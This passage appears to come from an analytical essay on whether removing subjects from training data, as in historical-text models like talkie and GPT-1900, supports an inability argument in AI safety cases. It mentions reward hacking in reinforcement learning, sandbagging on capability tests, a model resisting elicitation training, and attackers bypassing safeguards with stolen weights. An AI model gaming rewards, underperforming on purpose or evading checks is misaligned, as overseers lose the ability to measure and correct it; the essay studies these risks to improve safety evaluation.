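"Mod 26" means that the count starts again after z. If a is 0, y is 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which wraps round to 3, or d. Decoding d gives 3 − 5 = −2, which wraps round to 24, or y. The prompt contained the complete encoding function, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

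Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may do, but the copied code has only three plus or minus signs, and reversing the right one solves the problem. A model that reversed one of the three at random would be right a third of the time. Even if it tried this in only 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.05/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%.

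Levine and colleagues do not report how often the model made the correct change. To rule out luck, an evaluator could give it many functions, ask it to undo some and repeat others, and check whether it reverses the right sign only when asked to undo a function.

On the more favourable reading, the model combined old knowledge with the Python supplied in the prompt. Its training text had plenty of arithmetic in which subtraction undoes addition, and shift ciphers go back to Julius Caesar. This is composition of the kind described in "Combining and extending trained skills", and it produced a working program in a language some sixty years newer than the training text. If no code had leaked into the data, the result is a counterexample to the claim that absence guarantees inability, though it is a very poor measure of how well talkie can program.

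### Fine-tuning on software repairs

In the model card *talkie-1930-coder*, another developer, ricdomolm, reported fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 trajectories of software repair. A trajectory records how an AI agent worked through a task, including the commands it ran and the changes it made. The developer gave the web-trained twin the same fine-tuning, then tested both models on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects.

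The fine-tuned talkie solved an average of 20 tasks (4.48%) over five runs, with a range of 16 to 23. Its twin, which was pretrained on the modern web, averaged between 25 and 26 tasks (5.75%) over three runs. Talkie therefore solved nearly four-fifths as many tasks as its twin, even though its pretraining text ended before the first electronic computer was built.

The difference may be partly chance. The model card gives ±0.69 percentage points for talkie and ±1.04 for the twin. The first figure matches the standard deviation between the five runs, so the second is presumably of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is then

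√(0.69²/5 + 1.04²/3) ≈ 0.68 points.

The observed difference, 1.27 points, is less than twice that. With so few runs, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. Repeated runs also cannot show how much the scores would change if the developer fine-tuned each model again. The figures come only from the developer's model card.

Both scores are very low. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) lists a modern model with four billion weights that solved 4.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and another of the same size, trained with the help of 400,000 trajectories, that solved 26.8%. Because talkie and its twin both fail about 95% of the time, a large difference in programming ability could produce only a small difference in score. An easier set of repairs would separate them better.

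Fine-tuning taught talkie to program, so its 4.48% is not evidence of an ability that appeared without training. If the trajectories averaged 10,000 tokens, they would contain a billion tokens of code, commands and error messages, equal to about 10,000 books. That would be less than 0.4% of the text in talkie's pretraining, but it is a lot of material about one subject.

The result does bear on how long a gap in pretraining lasts. Given only examples in the prompt, the old-text models were far behind their twins at Python. After fine-tuning on the missing subject, talkie was close to its twin on a different, harder test. Old prose may therefore have prepared the model to learn programming almost as well as web pages did, at least up to this low level. Finding out how much the prose contributed would require fine-tuning a third model from random weights. If it also solved about 4% of the tasks,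 the trajectories alone would explain the result.

### Physics after 1900

No model could be expected to guess Python's notation, because Python's designers were free to choose it. Discovering a physical theory is a different test, because the evidence for the theory may exist before the theory does. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

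Michael Hla's GPT-1900 (2026) is a small model, with 3.29 billion weights, trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then trained it further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics, and applied reinforcement learning with observations that contradict nineteenth-century theory, such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. The model has to explain why that theory cannot account for them.

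In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, a bright enough beam of any colour should eventually deliver the necessary energy. In fact, light below a certain frequency releases no electrons however bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as packets, each with an energy

E = hf

where f is the frequency and h is a constant. A brighter beam has more packets, but no single packet has more energy.

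The card gives this version a score of 0.58 on Hla's physics test and lists a later version as the best. The score indicates partial success but is hard to interpret because the card does not explain the scale. Hla also chose the copy of the model saved at training step 385, where the score peaked, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a model would do on new problems.

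The prompts may contain much of the answer. Heinrich Hertz observed the photoelectric effect in 1887, but physicists needed years of experiments to establish which details mattered. Someone who writes a prompt describing the effect of colour and brightness, and adds that existing theory fails, has already selected the decisive facts, so the model has far less to discover than a physicist of 1900 did. A fairer test would mix these observations with others that the old physics explains correctly, and the model would have to identify which ones are a problem.

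Reinforcement learning can also bring in modern knowledge, even if the training text never mentions quantum physics. Scores from a person or another model with knowledge of the accepted explanation will tend to favor answers that resemble it. If each training step has 64 attempts, each scored 0 or 1, the scores from 385 steps could convey up to 64 × 385 = 24,640 bits, far more than it takes to point a model towards the idea that energy comes in packets.

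The model may earn high scores without reasoning better, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, it could learn that the judge gives high scores to any answer that calls the old theory inadequate and proposes something discontinuous. According to the card, users should expect good results only on physics prompts. Testing the model on contradictions from an area of physics not used in the reinforcement learning would help show whether it had learned more than a style of answer.

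GPT-1900 is therefore weak evidence that a model can reach a theory missing from its data. Its failures are equally weak evidence against this, because the model is very small and was trained on little text.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

All these tests assume that the training data contains no text from after the cutoff, but some later text got into talkie's. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong date. It had therefore learned some later facts, though not well.

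Levine and colleagues describe this knowledge in an earlier version with seven billion weights. The version with 13 billion could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers had filtered the data with a classifier that detects later text from short sequences of words, but it missed some documents. Possible sources of later text include misdated books and introductions added later to old ones. Modern AI systems for reading scanned pages also sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

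Even if mistakes let in only one token in 100,000 from after 1930, talkie would have trained on 2.6 million such tokens, or about 26 books.

Modern influence can also enter when a developer teaches the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the list style of modern websites. The software-repair experiment avoided this problem because it started from the base model.

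In June 2026, Luo and colleagues presented TypewriterLM, a model with which they tried to keep a stricter cutoff. It has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Wilkowski (2026) explains in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that such a model should describe a computer as a person who does calculations. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the data. In the examples that taught the model to follow instructions, each answer could use only words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words.

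To test the cutoff, the researchers asked each model to explain historical events from Wikipedia and give the year of each. They kept the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify, and used the same model to judge the answers. Under the strict rule, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail not given in the question. The relaxed rule required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events that each model recalled.

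| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 instruction examples | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 instruction examples | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
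| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low figures for later events may understate leakage, because the models also failed to recall many earlier events. A rough correction is to divide the rate for later events by the rate for earlier ones. This gives about 1.7% (0.9/53.3) for the chat version of talkie and about 3% (0.6/20.3) for the TypewriterLM version with the most instruction examples. These figures estimate the share of later events that leaked into the training data, assuming the data covers leaked events as thoroughly as earlier ones. Leaked events probably get much less coverage, so the true shares could be higher, but they could also be lower because a lucky guess can satisfy the relaxed rule.

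A single round of questions can also miss a leak. In the table, talkie's strict score for later events is zero, but in an earlier run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. One leak was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The other, in an earlier version of the model, was information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both appeared in long-running official publications, one begun in 1882 and the other in 1789. The library catalogue can list every volume of such a series under the first volume's year, so volumes printed decades after 1913 passed the date filter.

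Leaks make a model look more able than its intended training data would allow, so they cast more doubt on its successes than on its failures. They matter more for the physics test than for the Python test, because one stray paragraph about Einstein could reveal the idea that light comes in packets, whereas a few stray pages on computing would not teach a model to program. The old-text models also scored poorly on Python, so probably little or no code had leaked into their training data.

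### Larger models

Improvement at Python has been slow, so the obvious next step is to train larger models. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a GPT-3-level successor and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. But in September, the benchmark *Chronologic* (2026) still used the 13-billion-weight talkie as its historical model, and in October Wilkowski wrote that there was still too little ready-to-use historical text for very large models.

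*Chronologic* also shows that talkie is much less capable than current systems, even on questions about its own period. Its base version was the best of the tested models at assigning high probability to authentic answers from the past. When the models had to write their own answers, however, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. So talkie's failures at programming or physics reveal little about what a more capable model could do without training on those subjects.

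A larger model may also learn more from any later text that leaks into its training data, and Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem with scale. If a successor to talkie solves many more Python problems, its developers will need to search its training text for later material on computing before they can attribute the improvement to generalisation.

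## Training coverage as a safety argument

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to show that it is acceptably safe. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and a company maintains its safety case from the start of development until it retires the system.

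The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. A control argument is that the model might do harm if left alone, but safeguards such as an output filter prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model is safe because it consistently behaves well. Someone who infers safety from gaps in the training data is making an inability argument, usually without the tests that normally support one.

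### How an inability argument is built

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into six claims:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has listed the ways in which users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to test and which a model would have to manage before it could carry out anything on the list.
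3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on examples of people doing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do these tasks.
5. The model will keep failing throughout the period of release, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies, compared with real attackers.

A developer can show fairly directly that the third claim holds. The last three are harder to support because they concern methods nobody has tried and changes that have not happened yet. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, meaning that the model should also fail much easier versions of the dangerous task. They think inability arguments could be strong for weak models but are of little use for very capable ones. A model that could automate half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous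 abilities too.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks. It divides its main claim, that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

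The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They can then test the model alone, with a person supervising it, or as an assistant to people attempting the exercises.

A low score could also mean that the evaluators used poor prompts and tools, or that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The template therefore asks for evidence about the testing itself. Against the most sophisticated attackers, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain, and independent reviewers should read the transcripts. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. For example,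 a government with a private collection of software vulnerabilities could fine-tune the model on better examples than the evaluators had.

Some parts of the template are assumptions with no supporting evidence. One is that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues mark these assumptions, so critics can see where to object.

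### Where a statement about training data fits

The template contains no claim about what the pretraining data lacked. Clymer and colleagues discuss data filtering, but they class it with unlearning as a control measure. The developer would remove dangerous facts from the model and then keep checking whether it had relearned them. They rate this approach as weak to moderate in strength and say developers must combine it with other arguments, since many harmful strategies require no specific facts. For instance, a model might persuade people to help it, and removing its persuasion skills could damage its general reasoning.

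A developer who wanted to rest an inability argument on training coverage would have to establish five claims:

1. Nobody can do X without a certain body of knowledge.
2. The developer removed nearly all of that knowledge from every stage of training.
3. The model cannot reconstruct the knowledge from the remaining data, by combining other skills, or through reinforcement learning.
4. The model is of little use for X even to people who supply the missing knowledge themselves.
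5. Nobody can cheaply train the knowledge back into the model while it is in use.

Records of the training data provide direct evidence about only the second claim. Specialists in the subject have to judge the first, and the other three require experiments on a trained model. The second claim also covers fine-tuning examples, text written by other models and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, so the developer has to check it again after every round of further training.

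Coverage evidence can still strengthen an ordinary inability argument in two ways. If a critic suspects that a low test score reflects sandbagging, the developer can respond that a model cannot hide knowledge it never acquired. The developer can also address how long the inability will last by citing retraining experiments, such as those of Rathi and Radford, which measure how much text it takes to restore a missing subject. The data need not be perfectly clean for either use, as long as the developer can estimate how much material on the subject remains.

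### What developers claim from filtering

By 2025, leading developers were finding it hard to make inability arguments about biology. O'Brien and colleagues quote three examples. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro over the next few months could produce a model that reached the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that later ones would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds.

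Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, but two accounts from 2026 make only modest claims for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, pornographic and similar content, and unnecessary personal data from Beam's pretraining text, with the stated aim of reducing safety risks. The developer plans to use detection tailored to individual harms in future training. The filtering already done therefore doesn't support an inability argument, because it gives no reason to think that Beam lacks any particular dangerous ability.

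Beam also shows why a statement about pretraining is incomplete. Its developers trained one model by large-scale reinforcement learning and another for safety, then transferred what both had learned into the final model. A list of the documents removed from pretraining would not show what the final model learned from the other two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. It mentions that Anthropic cleaned and filtered the training data, including by removing duplicates and using classifiers, but does not name any dangerous subject that Anthropic removed. The data also include text generated by other models. Anthropic bases its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons on tests of the trained model.

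Many of these tests used a version of the model that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. In one trial, seven chemists worked with the model while three others had only the internet. In another exercise, biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

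Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help significantly with known weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The judgment was based partly on the model's weakness at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors. These are weaknesses in skill, and inspecting the training data could not have established either.

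Anthropic has run a research project on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in scores for general knowledge, code and prose.

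Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of them and the filtered model about 8%, so about two-thirds of a small amount of knowledge remained. A safety case could cite this as evidence that filtering helps, but not that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to measure how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or prompting would restore.

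Their comparison of filters gives a strong reason to test the model trained on the filtered data. They first scored all but one type of classifier on labelled documents using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a classifier catches harmful documents without flagging harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to apply a written policy, scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Scanning all the data with Sonnet would have been too expensive, so the researchers tried it as a second stage after the small model. The combined filter did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge, and its score for that knowledge rose slightly.

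Chen and colleagues suspect that the labelled documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real pretraining text. A developer who reported only the classifiers' accuracy would have missed the problem, which appeared when the researchers trained models on the filtered data and questioned them.

### Removing information and controlling outputs

Even a perfect record of what a developer removed would not establish what the model can produce. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that people often confuse: removal, which means that certain data did not influence the model's weights, and suppression, which means that certain content does not appear in its output. Training a model from scratch without the data achieves removal but does not guarantee suppression.

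One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some from places such as Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model could still produce a recognisable Mickey. The developers had excluded one category of image, but information about what Mickey looks like remained in the photographs.

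Bogen and colleagues also point out that concepts have no natural boundaries. To prevent a model from generating pictures of Spiderman, a developer could remove the official images from the training data but would probably miss photos of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comics, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would also remove much that the developer wanted to keep. The same problem arises with any dangerous subject that shares methods and vocabulary with ordinary science.

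In another example, a developer removes all the data about one person but keeps data about similar people. A user gives the model the person's address and other public details, and the model infers something sensitive about that person's health. The model combines general patterns in its weights with facts in the prompt to reach a conclusion that was absent from its training data. The developer would not have thought to remove either the patterns or the facts.

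These examples vary in how much they show about dangerous abilities. Bogen and colleagues note that a model might generate a particular phone number even after all data about it have been removed, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Removing the data therefore can't guarantee that the number never appears, but the model would have nothing linking the number to its owner. Mickey Mouse is a better example, since the model produced him on request. But a drawing only has to resemble the character, whereas one wrong detail may make a long technical procedure fail. Partial information is therefore more likely to let a model reproduce a removed character than a removed procedure.

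Bogen and colleagues' last point applies to suppression as well as removal. Neither method controls what people do with a model's output, and a harmless-looking answer can contribute to a harmful project. Even if a developer shows that a model cannot explain a dangerous procedure, the model may still help someone order equipment, fix a computer program or translate a manual.

### The chance that at least one route is open

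Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but they suggest that later safety cases could assign probabilities to the claims and combine them. The following example uses invented numbers to do this for an argument from missing data.

A developer has removed a subject, and the ability could return in four ways. There is a 5% chance that enough of the subject remains in the data, a 10% chance that the model can compose the ability from other skills, a 20% chance that users can supply the missing information, and a 10% chance that someone can retrain the model at a realistic cost. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are closed is the product of the separate chances, so the chance that at least one is open is

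1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 1 − 0.616 ≈ 38%.

No single route has more than a 20% chance of being open, but the argument as a whole has a 38% chance of failing. A better filter might reduce that chance only slightly. If the developer removed every trace of the subject, the first route's chance would fall to zero, but the total would fall only to 35%. Closing the supplied-information route would lower it to 23%.

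The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false. Without it, the four separate chances still limit the total to between 20% and 45%. The total is 20% if the other routes are open only when users can also supply the information, and 45%, the sum of the four, if no two routes are ever open together.

A common cause would make several routes more likely to be open at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the subject is close to skills the model has kept. The table shows the percentage chance that each route is open if the subject is close to those skills and if it is not. The averages for the four routes are the same as before.

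| Route | Close to kept skills | Far from kept skills | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining data | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Composition | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Supplied information | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Retraining | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
| At least one | 88 | 17 | 31 |

The overall chance that the argument fails is now 31% instead of 38%, because the routes tend to be open in the same cases. But if a developer's subject turns out to be a close one, the argument almost certainly fails. It therefore makes sense to study how close the subject is before spending more on the filter.

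Dependence between the routes also changes what a developer should conclude from a single test. Suppose an evaluation finds the composition route open, and the developer blocks it with further training. With the figures in the table, the finding makes it 80% likely that the subject is close to kept skills, and raises the chance that users can supply the missing information from 20% to 50%. If the routes were independent, that chance would still be 20%.

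The four chances leave out attacks that need two routes together, such as the fine-tuning followed by supplied documents that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested. If there is a 15% chance that such a combination works when every single route is closed, the independent total becomes

1 − (0.616 × 0.85) ≈ 48%.

This is higher than the earlier maximum of 45%, since it adds a fifth way for the argument to fail.

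No experiment has measured these probabilities for a leading model. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their own template because they thought numbers would suggest a precision nobody has. The example is useful mainly for showing which assumptions affect the answer most.

### When absence is strong or weak evidence

The probabilities in such a calculation depend on the subject and on how people will use the model. The table lists the five conditions that seem to matter most, based on the experiments.

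| Condition | Absence is stronger evidence | Absence is weaker evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or skills | X needs many unrelated facts | X is a skill, or a tendency to behave in some way | Knowing some unrelated facts does not help a model to infer the rest |
| Distance from kept skills | X uses ideas and methods found nowhere else in the data | X combines skills that the model uses for other purposes | A filter leaves the component skills in place |
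| Access to tools | The model works alone, and users cannot supply documents | The model can search, read long documents and run programs | Missing information can arrive after training |
| Weights | Closed, with the developer controlling all further training | Open, stolen, or available for fine-tuning by customers | Others can train the missing subject back in |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | None, or only on tasks unlike X | On easier tasks that use the same skills, at which the model sometimes succeeds | The model practises methods that no document showed it |

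The first row agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts. It concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. It also says that the relationship between training data and the abilities that emerge is not yet fully understood, so the table is only a guide to likely cases.

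The same subject can fall in different columns on different rows. Specialist biology may involve thousands of separate facts, which favours the argument from absence, but a model with a search engine can look many of them up. On the first two rows, the argument is weak for computer attacks, because they involve skills close to ordinary programming. Claude Mythos Preview would be an example, since Anthropic reportedly said that its security skills followed from general improvements.

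The row on weights concerns evidence about what a model will be able to do after release. Absence from the training data is weaker evidence of this when anyone can retrain the model. But filtering may be a more valuable safeguard for such models, because its effects are harder to undo than those of the alternatives. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so its safety case has to anticipate future attacks more thoroughly. The developer of a closed model can change the service when someone finds a new way to supply the missing information.

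### Why a developer might trust filtering more than tests

A defender of coverage evidence can argue that these objections hold filtering to a stricter standard than tests. An evaluation tests for an ability after it has formed and may miss it, as happened with the password-locked models. Filtering acts before the ability forms, and if the model never learns the subject, it doesn't matter whether an evaluator would have found the right prompt.

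Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why even fine-tuning might fail to reveal an ability a model has. The examples may demonstrate a method that does not suit the model, even though it could succeed with a different one. The training may run into technical problems, or the examples may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Failure under reinforcement learning is even weaker evidence of inability, because this kind of training can only strengthen successes that the model happens to produce.

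Tests also go out of date because people keep finding better ways to use an existing model, such as connecting it to new software that plans its work and checks the results. A model that failed every evaluation before its release may pass one a year later with the same weights. Knowledge that filtering removed stays missing from those weights, although better software may make it easier to find elsewhere.

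The argument is especially strong for stolen weights. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. If the developer had filtered the training data, the thief would still have to provide the missing knowledge or train the model on it.

Filtering might even make tests more reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. A model that knew less about such strategies might be less able to deliberately underperform on tests. They have not tested this, and deliberate underperformance depends on a model's disposition as well as its knowledge, so there is less reason to expect filtering to work.

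This is a good reason to add coverage evidence to a safety argument that would otherwise rely on tests alone. It does not justify dropping the tests, because filtering "before the ability forms" prevents the ability only if it would have come from the removed documents. The model might instead compose the ability from other skills or discover it in reinforcement learning.

### How coverage and tests check each other

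Filtering and testing together can justify more confidence than either can alone, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Filtering fails when it misses documents or when the model acquires the ability another way. Testing can detect both failures because it examines the finished model. Testing fails when evaluators do not elicit an ability the model has, but successful filtering makes such an ability less likely to exist.

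Another set of invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose that without filtering there is a 90% chance that someone could obtain the ability from the model, and that filtering reduces this to the 38% calculated above. A test would find an obtainable ability 80% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. If the filtered model passes the test, the chance that the ability is obtainable after all is

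(0.384 × 0.2) / (0.384 × 0.2 + 0.616) ≈ 11%.

An unfiltered model that passed the same test would have a 64% chance of providing the ability, compared with 38% for a filtered model that was not tested and 11% for a filtered model that passed.

This result assumes the test works as well on a filtered model as on any other. The abilities that survive filtering may be the hardest to find. If they appear only when a user supplies a long manual, and the evaluators tried only short questions, the test might detect them 40% of the time. The chance after a pass would then be 27%.

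Filters and tests can also miss the same topics. O'Brien and colleagues compiled their list of forbidden terms from the papers that WMDP's developers had collected. A filter built this way is likely to remove the topics WMDP covers, but both may miss a dangerous topic absent from those papers. A developer who wanted to show that a model was safe would need further questions from specialists who had not seen the filter or the papers behind it.

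An unfiltered twin makes the combination much more informative. Suppose evaluators use the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning on both models, and the ability appears only in the unfiltered one. They then know their methods can bring out the ability when it exists, so weak methods are a less likely explanation for the filtered model's failure. If both models fail, the evaluators learn nothing about the filter, because the ability may be too difficult for either model or the methods too weak.

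Training a twin of a leading model would be very expensive. A developer could train smaller pairs instead, but would have to assume that the results hold for larger models. Bogen and colleagues also warn that two models trained on the same data can give noticeably different outputs, because training involves chance. A small difference between one filtered and one unfiltered model may therefore be due to chance rather than the filter, and the developer would need to train several pairs to find out.

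### Layered safeguards

If an inability argument leaves a substantial chance of failure, other safeguards have to reduce the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a release period. Suppose, pessimistically, that someone is certain to try to use the model for harm and that anyone who obtains the ability will succeed. If there is a 38% chance that the ability is obtainable, the other safeguards can together fail at most about 0.26% of the time, since 0.38 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.001.

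Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would not meet this target, but three would, because all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. However, safeguards often fail together. Prompt filters, answer filters and account monitoring all depend on the model running on the developer's computers, so someone who steals the weights can avoid all of them. A 1% chance of theft contributes 0.38 × 0.01, or 0.38%, to the risk, and adding more filters to the service cannot reduce that figure.

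Layers of protection therefore help most when they guard against different attacks. Filtering the training data still limits a stolen copy of the model, but it does little when someone pastes a manual into a prompt. A prompt filter may catch the manual, but a thief can run the stolen model without it. Anthropic uses several measures for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including classifiers that block requests as they arrive, restricted access for approved users, payments for reports of ways around the safeguards, and security against the theft of weights. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about a restricted area of biology in one of Anthropic's apps, an earlier, less capable model answers it.

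An output filter brings some of the missing knowledge back into the system. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, and it usually learns to do so from pictures of Spiderman. Similarly, a developer who removes a dangerous subject from a model may train a classifier on that subject to guard the model. A classifier that only labels text reveals much less than a model that writes it, but the developer still has to protect both the classifier and its training data. Otherwise an attacker could use that data to teach the filtered model the subject it lacks.
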